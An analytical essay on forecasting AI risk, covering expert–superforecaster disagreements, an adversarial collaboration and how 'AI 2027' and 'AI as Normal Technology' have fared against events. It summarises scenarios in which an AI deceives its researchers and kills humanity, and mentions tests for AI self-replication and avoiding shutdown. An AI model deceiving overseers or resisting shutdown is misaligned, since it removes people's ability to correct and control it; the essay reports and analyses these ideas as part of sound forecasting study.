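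The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are also right about extinction. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the results look about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But that treats the four results as independent, when the same rapid improvement in AI models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single observation, the ratio is closer to 2.5 (24.6% divided by 9.7%). These forecasts are also only about how fast AI improves. A superforecaster can admit that she was wrong about that and still think extinction very unlikely, because it would be hard to kill everyone.

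The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. But the questions were a poor test of who can foresee an upheaval. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change. The superforecasters have good reason to expect faster progress in AI than they did in 2022, but the results don't show that better forecasters are more worried about extinction.

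### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test of debate. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and had too many other questions to think about. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration that covered only AI and had fewer participants and more support.

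Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

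The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two sides then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

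| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9, but the debate may have caused little of this. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this attention was the reason. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

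Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing mistake. The group's median forecast rose slightly, while its mean fell. The project had no third group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so it couldn't measure how much of the change was due to events.

### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they gave the probability of the event it asked about and their forecast of existential catastrophe if that event happened.

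Those answers determine what the forecast should be if the event doesn't happen. Let p be a person's forecast now, c her probability for the event, q₁ her forecast if it happens and q₀ her forecast if it doesn't. To be consistent, she needs

p = c·q₁ + (1 − c)·q₀.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person whose forecast of AI risk is 25%. She thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it did. Her forecast must then rise to 29.7% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The event could be a breakthrough in AI safety by 2030. If there is no breakthrough by then, she should be a little more worried than she is today.

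The same equation limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Expecting to move only a little is therefore not a sign of a closed mind.

The value of information measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer to a question. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, an answer that moves her from p to q is worth

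D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is zero if she doesn't move, and it rises steeply as she moves further. The value of the question is the average over both answers:

value of information = c·D(q₁) + (1 − c)·D(q₀).

In the example, using base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the question is worth 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013. The maximum is 0.244, the value of learning the answer to the main question itself when her forecast is 25%. Learning whether the event happens is therefore worth about 5% as much to her as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

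That was typical of the best questions anyone found. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are low, but the forecasts are about 2100, so it would be surprising if a question settled the matter by 2030.

The two sides also wanted to know different things. The questions most useful to the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. For example, their median forecast would fall to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. Both groups gave such a solution a median probability of 5%, but the median sceptic wouldn't have changed her forecast if one were found. Sceptics were more interested in whether anyone would develop technology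 capable of killing everybody, and whether AI systems would try to gain power in the real world.

For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question would not have changed their forecasts. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1%.

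Relying on people whose judgment you trust is sensible, since they may notice evidence that you miss. But doing so doesn't establish what that evidence would be. If everyone in a group waits for the others to start or stop worrying, the group can stay wrong for a long time.

Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person on each side wouldn't have changed her forecast if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, some because it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful. Eight thought it would make one less likely, some because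 it would show that people had learned to control AI, and four saw no effect.

Fast and slow economic growth are an obvious contrast for opposed scenarios, but these participants would still have argued about whether a boom made extinction more likely, even if it proved one economic forecast right.

### The best shared crux

One question did seem likely to bring the two sides closer. By the end of 2030, will METR or a similar group conclude that AI models can make copies of themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael:

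| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two sides' probabilities for the event by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by this figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. They report 21.5, apparently because they measured a 5.35% fall in disagreement on their logarithmic scale and then applied it to the 22.7-point gap. By either figure, the best crux they found would narrow the gap by only about one point.

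If METR finds these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael widens, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If METR doesn't find them, Yael becomes less worried and the gap narrows, but they still don't meet in the middle.

Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average. If we use her own 31.5% probability for the event instead of 22%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The expected gap narrows only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than she does. A good shared crux is therefore something that people disagree about now and will be able to check later.

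The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake if METR found these abilities, raising her forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but she gave that finding only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would be reassured, because the finding would show that the tests worked. The same result could therefore make a sceptic more worried and a concerned participant less worried, bringing their forecasts closer together for different reasons.

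### Why the forecasts stayed apart

One possible explanation is that the two sides never properly understood each other. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

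The 2023 collaboration counts against this as a general explanation. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could list the concerned group's main arguments, including instrumental convergence, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 points. Field's correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement moderate, which seems right. They asked all participants at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. They didn't test this at the start, so we can't tell how much the participants had learned from each other. Listing an argument is also easier than seeing why somebody finds it convincing, and a few participants still felt misunderstood.

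The two sides also expected different things to happen by 2030, but that explains little of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe. The median forecasts would be 25% and 1% if METR finds the dangerous abilities and 22.8% and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the two sides would be more than 20 points apart either way.

Several surprises together might have a bigger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that events like these are probably correlated, and that nobody asked participants how they would respond to combinations. But even if ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, about 60% of the original disagreement would be left.

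Expectations about the more distant future explain more of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would continue to need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

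The two sides came closest when the organisers asked about a much longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| When AI causes at least one of these disasters | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
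| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the risk over a thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, even though their forecasts for 2100 differed by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that many sceptics had more doubt about when a disaster would happen and how severe it would be than about whether AI was dangerous.

But the agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because the two sides were often imagining different disasters. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Dividing a risk into many kinds of disaster also tends to inflate people's estimates, as support theory predicts. The sceptics' four figures in the table add up to 110%, though medians don't have to total 100%. Also, nobody has a record of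 accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

The remaining explanation is that the two sides see the world differently. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Concerned participants also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally thought the world more resilient, and that the two sides disagreed about how well humanity could coordinate. Field's survey found a similar split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

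This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because "worldview" can become a label for any disagreement the other explanations don't cover. If it is right, the same people should disagree in similar ways about other subjects. The tournament offers weak evidence for this, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every kind of extinction. A better test would be to ask sceptics and concerned participants about old disputes over other technologies, and see who trusted theory over precedent and who turned out to be right.

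The debate also lacked new evidence. The participants in the AI project could exchange arguments and make forecasts, but they couldn't run an experiment to test their forecasts for 2100. In other fields, opponents can often run a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, but some had learned when each side's intuition held.

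### People with less settled views

Field also tried to change experts' minds with a single text, giving each expert one of four passages at random. The passages included a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference between the passages.

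People who know less about the subject seem easier to move. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, the audience heard a 13-minute talk by Soares, who argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterwards, people said how much they had known about the subject before:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
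|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with people who knew more. Their confidence also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. This makes sense if they had little evidence to weigh against a new argument. But the expert row is based on only two people who changed their answers.

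We can't tell from this event which way a balanced debate would shift newcomers' views. Kestin raised objections, but Soares gave the only talk, and the audience had come because of a book he co-wrote. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, and there was no comparison group. If a sceptic had given the talk, the newcomers' views might have shifted just as far in the other direction. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to hear one side or the other first, and measure their views again a month later.

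### Would meeting in the middle have helped?

A debate that ends without convergence hasn't necessarily failed, because agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate. In the tournament's short-term questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI achievements that later happened, and the experts gave them 24.6%. If both groups had settled on 17%, the superforecasters would have become more accurate and the experts less so.

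On green technology, the positions were reversed, and the superforecasters were closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A compromise of $4.00 would have made the superforecasters' prediction less accurate. Both groups were also too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In these cases, the true value never fell between the two groups' forecasts, so no compromise between them could have beaten the better one.

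The same applies to the risk of catastrophe. When the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, it became more accurate only if the best estimate, given everything known at the time, was below 22.5%. Nobody knows whether it was. The two sides could have ended up with better forecasts by understanding each other perfectly and changing nothing than by compromising.

People can also benefit from opposing forecasts without agreeing on a single one. In the tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it didn't beat extending past trends. An organisation that wants a number can therefore take the median of forecasts from both sides instead of waiting for a consensus, as long as it also keeps the separate forecasts.

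Opponents may also agree about what to do. Several sceptics in the 2023 project considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same policies as a 25% chance. That argument is convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, but less so for drastic measures such as stopping AI development for a decade, because a risk 25 times as large can justify a much greater sacrifice.

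## Two rival accounts of AI's future and how they have fared

The two sides in those debates disagreed about 2100, so nobody can score their main forecasts yet. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the opposed pair from April 2025, are easier to check because they also cover the first few years after publication. By December 2026, 20 months had passed.

### From automated research to superintelligence

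Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, started from the present, asked what would happen next, and kept asking until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the story and began again, many times. The finished version follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research:

1. In early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them.
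2. In March 2027, it has an AI that programs better than any human. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Other parts of research become the bottleneck, so algorithms improve only four times as fast.
3. Later in 2027, AI takes over the rest of the research. Algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, then 250 times and finally 2,000 times.
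4. Meanwhile the AI develops goals of its own, and lies to researchers about work that could expose them.

When the researchers find out, OpenBrain must decide whether to go back to a less capable model. AI 2027 has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, the government relies on the AI more and more, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, outside experts help build AI whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up controlling a superintelligence.

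These endings differ on whether humanity survives, but both follow from the same rapid acceleration of research. Someone who read only these two would have considered only one answer to how fast AI will improve.

The story is also faster than its writers expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues say 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, not the middle of their range. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a 20% chance that things go at least that fast.

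*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a scenario of the most likely future tends to show AI developing too fast. Such a scenario leaves out wars, terrorist attacks and sudden new laws because each is unlikely. But some such surprise will probably happen, and surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up. The essay predicted that people would look back on the AI 2027 scenario and think it was too fast.

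### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor pay more attention to the people and organisations that would use AI. In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI like a separate species. In slides on the subject, Narayanan divides technological change into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. People start using the products, and eventually society adapts to them.

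*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that most benefits and harms come in the later stages, so a sudden jump in ability doesn't cause a sudden jump in effects. Governments, employers and users therefore also get many chances to shape what happens.

The essay gives two main reasons to expect the later stages to be slow. One is safety. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether someone is likely to commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Such caution is often justified. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

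The other reason is that some knowledge comes only from the real world. An AI system learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe before trying it on more roads. Drug trials and economic policies are hard to speed up for similar reasons.

### Where the accounts part

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied to these arguments in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most eager users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital might take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

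These figures show that people can adopt AI without waiting for their employers, but someone who asks one question a month counts the same as someone who relies on AI all day. The number of users can therefore grow quickly while hours of use grow slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

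Neither figure matters much to the events in *AI 2027*, which require only that AI companies, the government and the military adopt AI quickly. Hospitals could lag for decades without preventing an explosion in research speed. The two accounts disagree mainly about what happens once AI companies automate their own research.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit on progress | How well AI can do research | How fast people can test and adopt AI in the real world |
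| Effect of automating AI research | Superintelligence within about a year | Better methods, but the outside limits remain |
| Whether AI must learn slowly from experience | No, it can learn to need less data, as a teenager learns to drive in months | Yes, where experiments are costly or dangerous |
| Main protection | Making AI share human goals before it becomes too powerful | Controlling how people and organisations use it |

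The AI Futures Project is right that no law of nature stops AI from learning as efficiently as a teenager. But even if an AI learned to drive faster, its developers would still have to prove that the car was safe enough for millions of passengers.

### What both sides agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published the joint article from the workshop between the two camps. Its central idea is strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it approached that point. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed.

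Both sides also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was then 2030, while his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland had medians of 2033 and 2035.

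Both sides also agreed that governments should require independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and that nobody should let today's AI control critical systems. Both would also want to know if a company was secretly making very rapid progress. This agreement may be the most useful part of the article for an official, who can support such policies without deciding who is right about 2035.

Their long-term forecasts differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years, people will do many jobs better than the best AI. They think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, not in a laboratory. The *AI 2027* side thinks companies will probably automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade.

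The article calls for measurements that would show early which future is coming, but says only that its authors are working on some. Most of the obvious candidates can't distinguish between the two accounts, since high test scores fit both, and so do embarrassing mistakes in booking flights. The two accounts suggest better tests: whether automating research tasks makes research as a whole much faster, and whether an AI trained in a laboratory can take over an unfamiliar job without years of adjustment.

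The newsletter Second Thoughts originally wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could separate the views before then. He expects useful evidence sooner, but worries that it won't change people's minds because it will take care to interpret. The newsletter then softened its claim to say that the views don't diverge "much".

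### How capability compares with the predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. In July they raised this to about 75%. These are some of the predictions they checked:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
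| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | It did so by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents attract attention but are unreliable and struggle to win users | Broadly right |

The programming score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the story. At 65% of the predicted pace, events that take a year in the story would take about 18 months. The leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

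The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and mostly avoided methods that would flatter them. Averaging the 15 predictions would have given 75% in February, and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the project grouped similar predictions first and reported the lower figure that resulted.

The grade for coding progress is less clear because it depends on which version of the forecast is used. By early 2026, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected April 2025 forecast and 0.66 times the pace in the graph that Kokotajlo and his colleagues originally shared, which contained an error. They had a good reason to compare progress with the corrected forecast too, but readers in 2025 had seen only the original.

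An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, gives each prediction its own page, with the evidence for and against it and a note on what would change the verdict. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the tracker's creator approves each change of status. This is a better record than a single percentage because it shows which parts of the scenario are ahead of schedule and which are behind.

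Even if every prediction for 2025 had come true, that would have been little evidence about which account is right. Most of the predictions extended existing trends, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expected test scores to keep rising. Readers who trust the scenario's ending because its early predictions came true are assuming that the same reasoning supports both.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

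The most important measure in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, this looked like its worst prediction, with progress at 17% of the expected pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland told Second Thoughts that the figure was misleading because they had since lowered their estimate of where AI stood in April 2025.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast and predicts 1.5 times by the end of the year. She later decides that AI wasn't helping at all at first and that the speed is now 1.25 times. Research speed has then risen by 0.05 from her original starting point, which is 17% of the 0.3 she predicted, but by 0.25 from the corrected one, which is 83%. She was nearly right about the pace but had overestimated how much AI was already helping, an error that favoured her story.

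There was little firm evidence at the time. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically said AI doubled their coding speed. The two studies covered different settings and tools, and the survey recorded impressions rather than measured times.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. One way to reach that figure is to attribute 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale:

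2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. For that range, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 times, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than it sounds.

The estimate still changed the group's forecasts sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported dates only slightly earlier than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, all three thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

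They reached these dates using several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them extend recent trends at the same company. Before the adjustment, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues say their attempt to find the model's mistake was highly preliminary.

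Kokotajlo had already moved his median for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030 during 2025. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He was right to respond to new evidence, but these shifts suggest that any date he gives could easily be off by a couple of years.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of METR's estimate. Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. These facts are a good reason to want an outside check, but they don't show the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that such scores are a poor guide to useful ability.

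### Narayanan's reply

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research work AI could do. Some readers saw the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, but Narayanan argued that they were skipping several steps. People can delegate a task without fully automating it. Automating every task may not automate the whole process, because somebody still has to do the hard-to-define work between tasks. An automated process may not speed up real progress, faster progress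 may not lead to further acceleration, and even self-improvement may not lead to superintelligence.

He also warned that scientists can become more productive while science slows down. If everyone uses similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

METR's November estimate came after this reply and casts doubt on one step in its argument. If the estimate is right, automation has already sped up progress at one company. Narayanan could answer that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, as often happens in science. But then he needs to say what evidence would persuade him within a few years. Otherwise, the *AI 2027* camp could be right for a long time before he had to admit it.

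In 2025, both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They now disagree about the near future. Kokotajlo and Lifland think something very similar to strong AGI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, while Narayanan sees no sign that it is close. The end of 2027 should therefore be a much better test of the two accounts than the end of 2025 was.

### How adoption compares with the predictions

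Forecasts of capability and adoption need separate scores, because someone can be right about one and wrong about the other. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say it was mostly wrong about the direction of AI's effects on society, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

Businesses and governments have taken up AI quickly. Kokotajlo told Second Thoughts in spring 2026 that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast in *AI 2027*. OpenAI and Anthropic together were then bringing in about $60 billion a year. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than in the scenario. Valuations have lagged behind the scenario. The leading company in *AI 2027* is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, while Anthropic sought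 a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it offered its shares in November.

Second Thoughts describes AI revenue as extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but low compared with what AI's test scores suggest it could do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this gap. They never claimed that nobody wants to use AI, so high revenue alone doesn't count against their account.

Software engineering is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early. Anthropic said in May that its Claude model had written 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, and Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

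This fits *AI as Normal Technology* well, but it hardly contradicts *AI 2027*. In that story, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026, but people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a lot. In both accounts, programmers still have work at this stage, supervising AI. The accounts differ on whether that supervision remains necessary once AI gets much better.

Comparing the two records is also slightly unfair to *AI 2027*. It attached dates and numbers to dozens of claims, so anyone can see where it went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a way of understanding cause and effect rather than a list of specific impacts, and say that many readers find it almost tautological. A claim that weak is likely to be true, but it is less useful for deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI in 2027 or 2047.

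### What reading both accounts does to people

Joshua Rothman read the two accounts back to back for the New Yorker's "Two Paths for A.I." (2025) and found it hard to keep both in mind and still function. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that reading both can leave someone better informed about the disagreement and less able to decide what to do.

Some readers may also treat evidence against one account as support for the other. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some of them seem to have moved towards *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might not understand the thesis, which doesn't depend on AI improving slowly. A disappointing model is evidence against rapid progress in capability, but it is much weaker evidence about how long useful AI takes to change a hospital.

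Field's experiment with four passages and Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard measured people's opinions about AI's future, but not whether their forecasts improved. No published experiment seems to have given people both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* and then scored their predictions.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one account, both accounts in either order, or an article of the same length on another subject. They would then ask everyone to forecast AI's test scores, company revenues and use at work over the next year. Scoring capability and adoption forecasts separately would show whether reading *AI 2027* improved one and worsened the other.

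### Three scenarios and a dispute about wording

The Forecasting Research Institute offered its expert panel three futures instead of two. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a useful assistant that can do much of the work of a researcher, programmer or travel agent but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. With rapid progress, it writes novels that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for the third future, which falls in between.

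Critics objected that the answer choices pushed people towards expecting a lot of progress. One critic thought that some abilities in the slow scenario already came close to AGI. The question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" was the right answer even if AI barely improved. An expert who expected almost no progress had no option that said so, and may have concluded from the choices that such a view was unreasonable.

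Defenders of the survey replied that panellists could give very low answers to other questions, so if the three scenarios had strongly distorted their views, those answers should look inconsistent with the 28%. They also argued that if the slow scenario had seemed wildly ambitious to experts, more of them would have chosen it.

The critics had a good response to this last argument. If 95% had chosen slow progress, defenders could have said that experts had not been misled by the wording, so neither result would count as evidence of a problem. Comparing the answers with answers to other questions is a better test, but nobody in the dispute did this in detail. The best check would be to give half the panel a fourth option, "slower than all of these", and see how much the other percentages changed.

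A second problem with the numbers was that panellists were asked to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid. She should answer 20% for rapid progress, even though she thinks there is no chance of it. The institute's report nevertheless presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Murphy, its lead author, agreed that the summary should mention the "best matching" wording and promised to revise it. One panellist admitted that he had misread the question.

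The survey suggests that many experts expected a future between the extremes, which is easy to forget when comparing *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*. It doesn't establish that experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress.

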